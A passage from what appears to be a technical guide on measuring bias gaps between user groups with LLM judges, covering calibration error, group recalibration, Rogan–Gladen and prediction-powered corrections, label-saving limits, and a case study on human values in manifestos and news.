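The usual summary of calibration, the error averaged over score bands, can miss all of this. The error is zero when the two sets of names are pooled, but 0.029 within each group. Even the group figures don't show that the errors run in opposite directions and distort the gap, because the measure ignores signs. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) also warns that a model's errors can average zero overall and still shift the estimated difference between groups.

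The banded error also depends on the width of the bands, as Radharapu and colleagues note, and on the size of the group. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten bands, chance alone would produce a measured error of about 0.14 in a group with 50 labels and about 0.014 in a group with 5,000. An evaluator who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the judge is worse for the smaller group.

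In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use two measures that don't have this problem. One is the difference between groups in the mean of label minus score, which equals the error in the soft gap. The other is the difference between the groups' recalibration intercepts, which corresponds to c in the formula above.

### Reusing a calibration at a different base rate

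The extra intercept also explains why a calibration fitted at one base rate can fail at another. If the judge has equal error rates everywhere, Bayes' rule gives

odds that a response is a true case = odds of the base rate × evidence from the score.

The evidence from a score is the ratio of how often true cases get that score to how often non-cases do. This ratio stays the same when the base rate changes, so the odds at every score change by the same factor and the log-odds shift by the same constant. For the two sets of names, that constant is the log-odds of 14% minus the log-odds of 6%, or 0.94.

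Suppose a developer releases a new version of the assistant, and the base rate of condescending answers falls from 10% to 3%. Answers that score 0.25 under the old calibration are now condescending 8.5% of the time. The developer could correct the scores by changing the intercept, but that requires the new base rate, which is what the evaluation is meant to measure.

Parikh and colleagues tested this with classifiers for tabular data, which they trained on data with equal base rates and tested on data with increasingly unequal ones. In classifiers built to have equal error rates across groups, the difference in error rates stayed small (0.05 at first and 0.03 at the largest shift). But the average of label minus score differed more between groups as the gap in base rates grew. An old calibration can remain valid when the relation between text and label stays fixed, as Card and Smith expect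 for readers' judgements.

### Letting the recalibration search for groups

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, describes a recalibration method, CaLLM, that needs no list of groups. The judge in its main experiments, Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B, reads two answers and states its confidence that a human would prefer the first. CaLLM converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, subtracts one list from the other and reduces the difference to between 4 and 32 features. It passes these features and the confidence to MCGrad, a program based on decision trees. MCGrad looks for combinations of features and confidence where the labels are on average higher or lower than the scores, and corrects the scores there.

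The researchers measured the remaining error in groups defined by which answer came first, which was longer, and whether either came from the judge's own model family. They sorted each group's comparisons by score and kept a running total of label minus score. Their error measure was the range of that total as a percentage of the group's size, which doesn't require dividing the scores into bands. The results for the length groups were as follows.

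| Dataset | Comparisons | Error before, % | Error after CaLLM, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU (safety prompts) | 73,900 | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.2 | 4.5 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 16.1 | 7.5 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 13.1 | 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 16.2 | 13.5 |

CaLLM had a lower error than Platt scaling and temperature scaling (a similar pooled method) in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. But the error barely fell on MT-Bench, where each fit had fewer than 600 comparisons.

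CaLLM can correct a bias without identifying the group if the features capture where the judge goes wrong. On the PKU data, the features predicted which answer came first no better than chance, but the error between position groups still fell from 12.3% to 2.8%. Giving CaLLM the groups helped further in most cases, and cut the error between length groups on PKU from 5.6% to 2.8%. The experiments didn't include groups of users, and the guarantee is weaker for rare groups, so an evaluator who already knows which groups to compare should include them in the recalibration.

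### Two checks on a labelled sample

After recalibrating the scores on the pool, an evaluator can test both assumptions about the judge on one labelled sample, drawn at random from each group's responses.

The first check is whether the group predicts the human label once the score is known. The evaluator can test whether c differs from zero, or compare the groups' shares of true cases within each score band. The judge of condescension fails this check in every band.

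In the second check, the evaluator tests whether the group predicts the score once the human label is known, by comparing the groups' scores for answers labelled condescending and then for those labelled harmless. The judge of condescension passes this check.

| Does group predict the label, given the score? | Does group predict the score, given the label? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Average the scores. |
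| Yes | No | Don't average the pooled scores. Recalibrate by group, or use hard labels with the threshold at the base rate and correct for the shrinkage. |
| Yes | Yes | Trust neither gap. Recalibrate by group, or correct each group's rate with its own human labels. |
| No | No | Collect more labels, unless the base rates are almost equal or the judge almost perfect. |

The last row follows because the two conditions cannot both hold when base rates differ. If neither check finds a problem, the sample is probably too small to show which condition fails.

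If the scores are calibrated, the standard error of a group's mean label minus score is

√(mean of s(1 − s) / number of labels).

CaLLM's researchers use the same formula to judge whether a group's error is larger than chance would produce. For an 80% chance of detecting an error in the soft gap at the 5% level, the evaluator therefore needs about

7.85 × 2 × (mean of s(1 − s)) / (error)²

labels per group. In the example, the mean of s(1 − s) is 0.065. Detecting the error of 5.8 points takes about 300 labels per group, and detecting an error of 2 points would take about 2,600. A "no" in the first column of the table is thus only as good as the sample. With 300 labels per group, the 95% interval for the error in the soft gap extends about 4 points in each direction.

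The second check needs enough true cases, which are scarce when the behaviour is rare. To detect a difference of 0.05 between the groups in the mean score of condescending answers, the evaluator needs about 250 such answers per group. Finding that many by random sampling means reading about 1,800 answers to A names and 4,200 to B names, and the 0.05 difference would shift the soft gap by only 0.7 points. Harmless answers are easier to collect, and a smaller difference in their mean score affects the gap more. About 600 per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.02, which would shift the gap by 1.7 points.

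An evaluator can find true cases faster by labelling more of the high-scoring answers. Each answer then needs a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection, or the second check will compare distorted distributions. The evaluator also needs fresh labels to test a recalibration by group, because fitting makes each group's mean score match its share of true cases in the sample used.

### Why a judge errs differently by group

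In a bias evaluation, the judge's input can contain clues about who the user is, even if the judge isn't given that information directly. The chatbot's answer can repeat the user's name, imitate their dialect or be in their language, and many evaluators also show the judge the user's request.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, measured the effect of such markers in two experiments with 19 models. In the first, the models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about people described in short biographies in which only the name varied. Most effects were small. With a Black-associated name instead of a white-associated one, the models labelled a person aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often and self-disciplined 6.0 points less often. In the second experiment, the models labelled 35 short texts, each written with the same content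 in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. They labelled the dialect version toxic 9.1 points more often, angry 15.3 points more often and professional in tone 77.4 points less often.

The direction of the bias also depended on whether names or dialect signalled race. The models rated people with Black-associated names hireable 3.1 points more often, but writers of the dialect 30.5 points less often. A judge that passes a test with names can therefore still be badly biased on dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors check for most often.

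Applying a threshold doesn't remove this kind of error. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that, at any threshold, a toxicity classifier was more likely to flag harmless posts in African American English than harmless posts in standard English.

Chatbots also refuse differently across languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes tested two chatbots in ten languages and compared a judge's labels with human ones. The paper reports that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided direct refusals, which would seem impolite. In other languages, including Malay and Telugu, the chatbots sometimes gave a warning followed by partial instructions for something harmful. A judge that looks for an explicit "I can't help with that" would miss the indirect refusals and might wrongly count the warnings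 with partial instructions as refusals. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks researchers to validate the judge in every language and to report the statistical uncertainty for each.

Political cues have similar effects. *LLMs as annotators*, by Vallejo Vera and Driggers, found that models judged political statements partly by the party named in them. Human coders in an earlier experiment had done this only for extreme parties. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that all the models in its test of political stance moved strong positions towards neutral. If one side's texts contain more strong statements, this lowers a judge's sensitivity for that side. On harmful content, some of the models applied the harmful label too rarely and others too often, so changing the judge can change the direction of the error.

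Models may rely on such cues most when the text is ambiguous. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), human and model labels of news articles agreed on strongly partisan topics but diverged on an election topic with a weaker partisan signal. On that topic, models without task-specific training seemed to respond to superficial wording. Fine-tuning on human labels reduced the problem.

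Human labels can have the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who found that widely used hate-speech datasets associated African American English with toxicity. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to label it offensive. Both checks treat the human labels as correct, so a judge with the same bias as the annotators will pass both.

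### What masking the group marker can and cannot fix

An evaluator can measure a marker's direct effect by having the judge score the same answers twice with only the name changed. This needs no human labels, so the evaluator can use thousands of answers and detect effects as small as 1.2 points, which a typical labelled sample would miss. The evaluator can't rely on the judge's explanations instead. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), a cue about education influenced verdicts, but most judges rarely mentioned it in their explanations.

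If the marker affects the judge's scores, the evaluator can mask it, for example by replacing every name with a placeholder or by hiding the request. This works when the marker is separate from what the judge has to assess, such as the stated author of a text. A University of Zurich study, described in UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, found that models judged identical texts differently once told who had written them, with a strong bias against Chinese authors.

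Dialect and language affect the whole text, so the evaluator can't remove them by deleting a single word. The evaluator could have another model rewrite every answer in standard English, but this might change the tone the judge is supposed to assess and would add the second model's errors.

Masking can also remove information that human readers use. Explaining what a variable is may be helpful to a beginner and condescending to a professional programmer. If human readers see who asked but the judge doesn't, the judge has to give the explanation the same score in both cases.

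Parikh and colleagues masked group information more thoroughly by removing it from classifiers' internal representations. When the groups' base rates differed, this increased the difference between groups in mean label minus score from 0.02 to 0.23 on income data, and from 0.01 to 0.10 for detecting fluid in the lungs on X-rays. The method pushes the two groups' scores towards the same distribution, so if it succeeds completely, the soft gap is zero whatever the true gap is.

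Masking names in the text is less drastic, but it can't make scores calibrated within each group either. The condescension judge already ignores names, and its soft gap is still 2.2 points instead of 8. An evaluator can hide the group from the judge, so that names can't influence the score, and still correct the gap by using the group to recalibrate the scores afterwards.

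## Correcting the gap with human labels

Recalibrating the scores by group is one of several ways to correct a gap with a labelled sample. An evaluator can also correct for the judge's error rates, divide the gap by the shrinkage seen in similar comparisons, or add the judge's average error back to each group's rate. All of these methods give the same answer when the judge errs equally in both groups, but they give different answers when it doesn't.

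The judge in the earlier tables, here called the even judge, finds half of the condescending answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, whichever name is on the request. An uneven judge differs only in wrongly flagging 69 of the 860 harmless answers to A names (8%) instead of 43. The true rates are still 14% for A names and 6% for B names, a gap of 8 points. The even judge's hard gap is 3.6 points. The uneven judge labels 13.9% of the A answers and 7.7% of the B answers yes, a hard gap of 6.2 points.

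### Undoing the error rates

Solving the earlier formula for a group's expected share of yeses gives

base rate = (share of yeses − false positive rate) / J,

where the false positive rate is 1 − specificity. This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, named after two epidemiologists who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the even judge it gives (11.3 − 5) / 0.45 = 14% for the A names and (7.7 − 5) / 0.45 = 6% for the B names.

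The evaluator has to estimate the error rates from the labelled sample. Pooling the labels of both groups gives one false positive rate, which cancels in the subtraction, so the corrected gap is the hard gap divided by J. This is correct if the two groups have the same error rates. For the uneven judge, the pooled false positive rate is 6.4% and J is 0.436, which gives corrected rates of 17.1% and 2.9%. The corrected gap of 14.2 points is further from the truth than the uncorrected 6.2 because, as with the food stamps, the unequal errors had already offset part of the shrinkage.

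Measuring the judge's error rates separately in each group recovers the true rates of 14% and 6%, but the measurement relies on few condescending answers. A random sample of 300 answers to B names contains about 18, so the estimated sensitivity for B could easily be 0.35 or 0.65 instead of 0.50.

### Dividing by a shrinkage measured elsewhere

An evaluator can also measure the attenuation factor (the judge's gap divided by the true gap) directly, on other comparisons that have human labels. Suppose three other pairs of name sets have gaps of 10, 6 and 2 points by human labels and 4.4, 2.9 and 0.9 points by the judge's hard labels. The slope of the best straight line through zero is

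(10 × 4.4 + 6 × 2.9 + 2 × 0.9) / (10² + 6² + 2²) = 0.45,

and dividing the new gap of 3.6 points by 0.45 gives 8. Yeste and Rosso apply this correction by moving each group's rate away from the overall rate, which stays where it was. The overall rate by the even judge is 9.5%, so the A names move to 13.5% and the B names to 5.5%. The gap is right, although both rates are half a point too low.

The method assumes that the new gap shrinks as much as the old ones did on average. This is a weaker assumption than equal error rates, because the slope already reflects any pattern of error that recurs in every comparison. If the judge had been uneven in the same way for the other name sets, the slope would have been about 0.78, and dividing the uneven judge's gap of 6.2 points by it would again give about 8. But if the slope were 0.45, taken from comparisons where the judge was even, the same division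 would give 13.8 points.

Yeste and Rosso therefore advise estimating the slope from comparisons of the same kind. They also warn that a slope estimated from few comparisons tends to overcorrect. For example, if the estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, the corrected gap is either 12 or 6 points, which averages 9, whereas the average slope of 0.45 would give 8. The method also can't repair a gap that the judge has reversed, because dividing by a positive slope doesn't change the gap's sign.

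### Adding back the judge's mean error

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects each group's rate by addition:

corrected rate = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human label − judge's value) on the labelled answers.

The judge's value can be a hard label or a soft score. With the even judge's hard labels, the expected result is 11.3 + 2.7 = 14% for the A names and 7.7 − 1.7 = 6% for the B names. With its soft scores, the expected results are 11.1 + 2.9 = 14% for the A names and 8.9 − 2.9 = 6% for the B names.

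PPI assumes only that the labelled answers are a random sample of the group's answers. It assumes nothing about the judge's errors, so it also gives a gap of 8 points for the uneven judge. But each group needs its own labels, because an evaluator who calculated one mean error from the pooled labels would add the same half point to both rates and leave the gap at 3.6 points.

A poor judge doesn't bias PPI, but it can make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by starting from the human labels and giving the judge a weight λ:

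corrected rate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's mean on all answers − judge's mean in the sample).

Suppose human readers label 16% of the sampled A answers condescending, and the judge labels 13% of the same answers condescending. The judge labels only 11.3% of all A answers condescending, so the sample probably contains too many condescending ones by chance. Plain PPI, which sets λ to 1, lowers the estimate from 16% to 14.3%. The best λ is roughly the slope from a regression of the human label on the judge's label. Here it is 0.54, which gives an estimate of 15.1%. If the judge's labels carried no information about the human labels, the best λ would be 0 and the estimate would stay at 16%.

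The name prediction-powered inference dates from 2023. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) points out that the method is a special case of one that statisticians published in 1994 for data with missing outcomes.

### Recalibrating within each group

The evaluator can instead recalibrate the soft scores separately in each group, then average the new scores over all of that group's answers. In the running example, these averages are 14% and 6%.

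Van der Laan and van der Laan show that this is also a form of PPI. After a linear or isotonic fit, label minus score averages zero in the labelled sample, so PPI's correction is zero. In large samples, a linear fit is as precise as PPI++, and isotonic regression is at least as precise as any other rescaling that keeps the scores in order. The compromise with a shared slope also leaves a mean error of zero in each group.

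### One gap under every correction

The table gives the expected gap under each correction. The last column shows the half-width of the 95% interval for the even judge, with 300 randomly sampled human labels per group and enough judged answers to make their sampling error negligible.

| Correction | Gap, even judge | Gap, uneven judge | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard labels) | 3.6 | 6.2 | – |
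| Rogan–Gladen, pooled error rates | 8.0 | 14.2 | ±2.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates by group | 8.0 | 8.0 | ±9.3 |
| Division by 0.45 | 8.0 | 13.8 | depends on the slope |
| PPI, hard labels | 8.0 | 8.0 | ±4.9 |
| PPI++, hard labels | 8.0 | 8.0 | ±4.2 |
| PPI, soft scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | ±4.1 |
| Recalibration in each group | 8.0 | 8.0 | ±4.0 |
| Human labels alone | 8.0 | 8.0 | ±4.8 |

Pooled Rogan–Gladen has a much smaller margin than the other methods, but only because it assumes the judge's error rates are equal across groups. Human labels alone would need more than four times as many labels to reach that margin. For the uneven judge, whose error rates differ between groups, pooled Rogan–Gladen gives an interval from about 10 to 18 points, which excludes the true gap.

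The corrections that work for both judges give estimates hardly more precise than those from the human labels alone. Soft scores help a little because they record the judge's confidence.

### How many labels a judge can save

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections for a single rate, using labels for a random sample of the responses under evaluation. They proved that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J. For hard labels, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest large-sample variance of any standard estimator. In their simulations, the PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, which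 was only 0.2, and so multiplies every sampling error by five.

The same ordering appeared in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. Chen and colleagues used two judges to estimate how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They kept a random 10% of the votes as labels and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, but the usual formula for a proportion would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from those labels alone. The judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, therefore seem not to have reduced the number of labels needed.

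Lee and colleagues still recommend Rogan–Gladen because their labelled sample may come from an older or specially built dataset with a different base rate. If the judge's error rates stay the same, Rogan–Gladen still gives the right answer in that case, but PPI doesn't. Suppose a new version of the assistant cuts the A names' true rate from 14% to 5%. The even judge now flags 7.25% of the answers. PPI adds the old correction of 2.7 points and gives almost 10%, while Rogan–Gladen gives (7.25 − 5) / 0.45 = 5%.

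They also supply an interval for the corrected rate that covers both sources of sampling error, with variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the share of yeses among n judged responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity and q₁ is the sensitivity. The sample contains m₀ non-cases and m₁ true cases. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 labels, these 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw labels almost never did, except near the crossing point, where the judge's two kinds of error cancel.

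Because the error rates don't depend on the mix of true cases and non-cases, the evaluator can choose that mix in the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between the two, based on a small pilot sample. True cases matter even more for a gap than for a single rate, because the false positive rate cancels out. With pooled error rates in the running example, 98% of the variance comes from the 60 condescending answers in the sample. A sample of 300 condescending and 300 harmless answers would cut the margin from 2.3 points to 1.1.

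Lee and colleagues also asked when a corrected judge beats using the same human labels alone. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, J must exceed 0.71 even at a base rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

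Switching to a better estimator can raise the savings only so far. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that a judge's hard labels can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The limit holds for every unbiased estimator that treats the judge as a black box, however many responses the judge labels. For the even judge, ρ² is 0.24 among the A answers and 0.16 among the B answers, so it can save at most 24% and 16% of the labels.

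Dorner and colleagues showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated model gives a good response. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This condition is easy to meet when the behaviour is rare. If 94% of answers are harmless, every judge that agrees with the human labels on 50% to 94% of all answers meets it. Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit for PPI with soft scores, under a similar condition. They also proved that high agreement doesn't guarantee any reduction in the labels needed, even if the judge gets the overall rate right.

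In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with hard labels, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Soft scores raised the factor, but it stayed below two for the strongest models. The limit is higher when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, a refusal judge whose labels correlate at 0.9 with human labels could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to 81%.

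When labels are very scarce, accepting some bias can lower an estimate's overall error. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but keep the error rates within plausible ranges derived from the labelled sample. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when they also split the responses by the judge's confidence. However, they estimated single rates, and a bias that differs between two groups would also bias the estimated gap between them.

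### A shared correction with the wrong sign

Fiedler studied what happens when two evaluated models share one set of error rates. In the simulations, the true difference in accuracy was 5 points and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. One series varied J for the first model and kept J for the second 0.05 higher. The intervals from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction missed the true difference too often even at moderate values of J, and more often as J fell. The other series held J at 0.3 for the first model and raised it for the second. When the two values differed by 0.3, the shared correction gave an estimate further from the true difference than the raw labels did, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. In both series, the coverage of PPI++ with human labels on outputs from both models stayed close to the nominal 95%.

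Fiedler then tested the corrections on MMLU-Pro, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. A third of the questions served as the labelled sample. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Gemma were a new model with no labelled answers yet. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two columns use labels for both models, and brackets contain 95% intervals.

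| Subject | True lead | Raw labels | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−4.5 to +6.8) |
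| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.7 (−1.0 to +10.2) |

In biology, the judge accepted 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's, so the raw labels put Gemma, the better model, 12.7 points behind. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased the gap to 33 points, with an interval far from zero. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave −21.8 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval was over 100 points wide.

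PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead. Much of the overstatement was probably due to chance in which questions were labelled. The error rates Fiedler reports imply that Gemma led by about 13 or 14 points on the labelled third. PPI++ stays close to the human labels when the judge is this weak.

In law, the raw labels gave a nearly perfect estimate of the gap between the two models, but only by accident. They overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, so the errors cancelled. In mathematics, the shared correction produced a confident lead for the wrong model, even though J didn't differ significantly between the two models.

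Switching estimators doesn't avoid the problem. If the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, the raw difference is J times the true one, so any method that recovers the true difference has to divide by J. Fiedler proves that PPI++ becomes Rogan–Gladen if it has to work with another model's labels.

Fiedler compared models, so applying the result to groups of users is an inference, though the algebra is the same. If the correction uses error rates from group B, the corrected gap is the hard gap divided by J for B. This division also enlarges the two terms for unequal error rates in Schultzberg's formula. For the uneven judge, the corrected gap is 5.8 points too large.

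A bias evaluation may be safer than a comparison of models because one model writes all the answers. But it may be less safe if the groups write in different dialects or languages, or if the assistant refuses them in different styles.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the compared models before sharing a correction. That check is too weak for comparing groups on a rare behaviour. The uneven judge's J differs by only 0.03 between the names, yet the shared correction is wrong by about 6 points. With 300 labels per group, the interval for that difference is about ±0.28. The evaluator should also compare the false positive rates, but even they have a margin of nearly 4 points. An evaluator with labels from both groups can use them for PPI or recalibration, without assuming that the error rates match.

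### When the judge flags nothing

Some corrections fail completely if the judge never outputs yes. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated quality gate flagged none of the 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no yeses, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is (specificity − 1) / J, which is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

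In a collection of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate again flagged none. The developers had connected the gate to crashes and to fixed rules, but not to the judge's ratings.

A threshold above every score has the same effect in a bias evaluation. Both groups have a rate of zero, so the hard gap is zero and stays zero whatever it is divided by. PPI still works with these labels, because the mean error in each group's sample is the share that humans labelled positive. Keeping the raw scores is a better remedy, since they may still differ between the groups.

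### What to report

To judge a measured gap, readers need to see how much it depends on the threshold and the correction. A full report for the even judge, with PPI on soft scores and the same 300 labels per group, would contain the following.

| What to report | Two sets of names |
|---|---|
| Hard gap at several thresholds | 5.2 points at 0.1; 3.6 points at 0.4 |
| Soft gap | 2.2 points |
| Corrected gap, with the method and the source of the labels | 8.0 points; PPI on soft scores, random labels from each group |
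| Interval for the corrected gap | 3.9 to 12.1 points |
| Sensitivity in each group | 0.50 for A; 0.50 for B |
| False positive rate in each group | 5% for A; 5% for B |
| Mean of label minus score in each group | +2.9 points for A; −2.9 points for B |
| Labelled answers, and true cases among them | 300 and 42 for A; 300 and 18 for B |

The error rates and the calibration figures need intervals too, since 18 true cases say little about sensitivity.

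The interval for the gap must account for uncertainty in the correction. With 1,000 judged answers per group, the usual interval for the raw hard gap runs from 1.0 to 6.2 points and excludes the true gap, because it is calculated as if the judge's labels were correct. Fiedler uses the *bootstrap*. The evaluator redraws the human-labelled answers and the other answers at random with replacement, recalculates the correction and the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. When both groups sent the same requests, each redraw should keep the two answers to a request together.

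If J is low or the error rates differ between the groups, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

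## How much gaps shrank where the true answer was known

The corrections recover the true gap between the two sets of names because the example fixes the judge's error rates in advance. With a real judge, an evaluator can test the corrections only on text with enough human labels to show the true gaps. The closest test is Yeste and Rosso's study of human values in manifestos and news. They measured 703 gaps between groups with hard labels, averaged scores and several corrections, then checked the results against expert labels for 14,569 sentences.

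### The sentences and the classifier

The sentences come from ValueEval'24, a public benchmark of news articles and party manifestos in nine languages. Its organisers machine-translated the texts into English. A separate team of annotators for each language marked which of 19 values each sentence appeals to. For example, a sentence about underwater noise harming marine animals appeals to "universalism: nature". On average, each value appears in about 3% of sentences.

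Yeste and Rosso's main judge was a trained classifier, not a chatbot. It averaged the probabilities of three fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a small language model. They fitted every threshold and correction on 523 validation documents and tested them on 522 other documents.

The test covers 19 gaps between manifestos and news, one for each value, and 684 gaps between languages (36 language pairs times 19 values). For each method, Yeste and Rosso fitted a straight line through zero to the measured gaps against the annotators' gaps, and used its slope as the estimate of the attenuation factor.

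Yeste and Rosso set thresholds in several ways, including the default of 0.5 and the single threshold that maximised macro-F1 on the validation documents, which was between 0.23 and 0.29. They also used the *matched* thresholds described earlier, with which the classifier finds each value as often as the annotators did. For a value with a base rate of 3%, the matched threshold is whatever score labels 3% of the sentences yes, which may be well above a threshold set at the base rate, 0.03.

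The table shows the attenuation factors, with 95% intervals in brackets. The second column is the estimated number of value mentions in the whole test set divided by the number the annotators counted.

| Method | Total | Manifestos against news | Between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, threshold 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.72 (0.57–0.85) | 0.38 (0.32–0.47) |
| Hard labels, threshold tuned for macro-F1 | 1.28 | 1.17 (0.96–1.33) | 0.69 (0.58–0.81) |
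| Hard labels, matched thresholds | 1.01 | 0.96 (0.80–1.10) | 0.58 (0.49–0.67) |
| Averaged raw scores | 1.14 | 0.89 (0.74–0.98) | 0.50 (0.43–0.57) |
| Averaged calibrated scores | 1.00 | 0.66 (0.55–0.74) | 0.37 (0.31–0.42) |
| Matched thresholds, pooled Rogan–Gladen | 1.04 | 2.56 (2.01–3.11) | 1.60 (1.32–1.85) |
| Averaged scores, pooled error correction | 0.99 | 2.99 (2.36–3.52) | 1.73 (1.44–1.96) |

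Tuning for macro-F1 inflates the total because F1 ignores the sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabelled. When a value is rare, applying its label to more sentences raises the score, even if many of the extra labels are wrong.

Calibrated averages get the total exactly right, but they shrink the gaps between manifestos and news by a third and the gaps between languages by almost two thirds.

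### Why matched thresholds worked for manifestos and news

Dividing the uncorrected factor in the table by the corrected one gives a rough estimate of J, because Rogan–Gladen divides each value's gap by J. For matched thresholds, the estimate is about 0.37 for both kinds of gap (0.96 / 2.56 and 0.58 / 1.60). With equal error rates, the attenuation factor would therefore be about 0.37 in both columns, but the measured factor was 0.96 for manifestos and news and 0.58 for languages.

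The difference comes from unequal error rates. For example, annotators found the value "universalism: concern" (equality and justice for everyone) 10.2 points more often in manifestos than in news. The classifier found 55% of the true cases in manifestos but 41% in news. It also wrongly flagged 8.1% of the other sentences in manifestos and 2.8% in news.

If both groups had the news error rates, the hard gap would have been 0.38 × 10.2 = 3.9 points. The higher sensitivity and extra false alarms in manifestos add 6 or 7 points, so the earlier formula for unequal error rates gives a hard gap of 10 to 11 points for any manifesto base rate from 10% to 20%. The shrinkage and the added points almost cancel, which leaves the hard gap close to the true 10.2 points. Pooled Rogan–Gladen still divides the hard gap by J and gives 30.4 points.

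The other values follow the same pattern. The more a value was concentrated in manifestos, the more the classifier's false alarms for it were concentrated there too, with a rank correlation of 0.78 on the test documents. One reason may be that manifestos that often appeal to a value also contain many sentences that almost do. In the earlier example, noisy severity ratings produced extra false alarms in the same way.

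Yeste and Rosso tried three corrections for pooled error rates, and all three inflated the gaps between manifestos and news, by factors of 2.6 to 3.9. The worst was a procedure that repeatedly reweights the classifier's probabilities until they agree with the base rate they imply. All three still recovered the total to within 4%, so checking only the total would not have revealed the problem.

The algebra is more accurate about the effect of moving the threshold. It predicts that J rises as the threshold falls towards the base rate, and lowering the threshold from 0.5 to the one tuned for macro-F1 did raise the factor for languages from 0.38 to 0.69. Most of the base rates are far below 0.23, so an even lower threshold might have preserved more of the gaps while making the overcount even larger.

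### Why calibrated averages shrank the gaps

Recalibration exactly corrected the total of the averaged scores, which had been 14% too high, but it shrank the estimated gaps further. The attenuation factor fell from 0.89 to 0.66 for manifestos and news, and from 0.50 to 0.37 for languages. Recalibration had the same effect on the judge with two signals.

Yeste and Rosso recalibrated with Platt scaling on all the validation sentences, about 90% of which come from news. As with the two sets of names, this tends to leave the scores too low for the group in which a value is more common and too high for the other group.

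Most of the error falls on the smaller group. Suppose a value has a true gap of 10 points, which calibrated averages measure as 6.6. If the overall estimate is right and a tenth of the sentences come from manifestos, the estimate for manifestos is about 3.1 points too low and the estimate for news is 0.3 points too high. An evaluator who calibrates a judge mostly on answers to a majority group should likewise expect larger errors for smaller groups.

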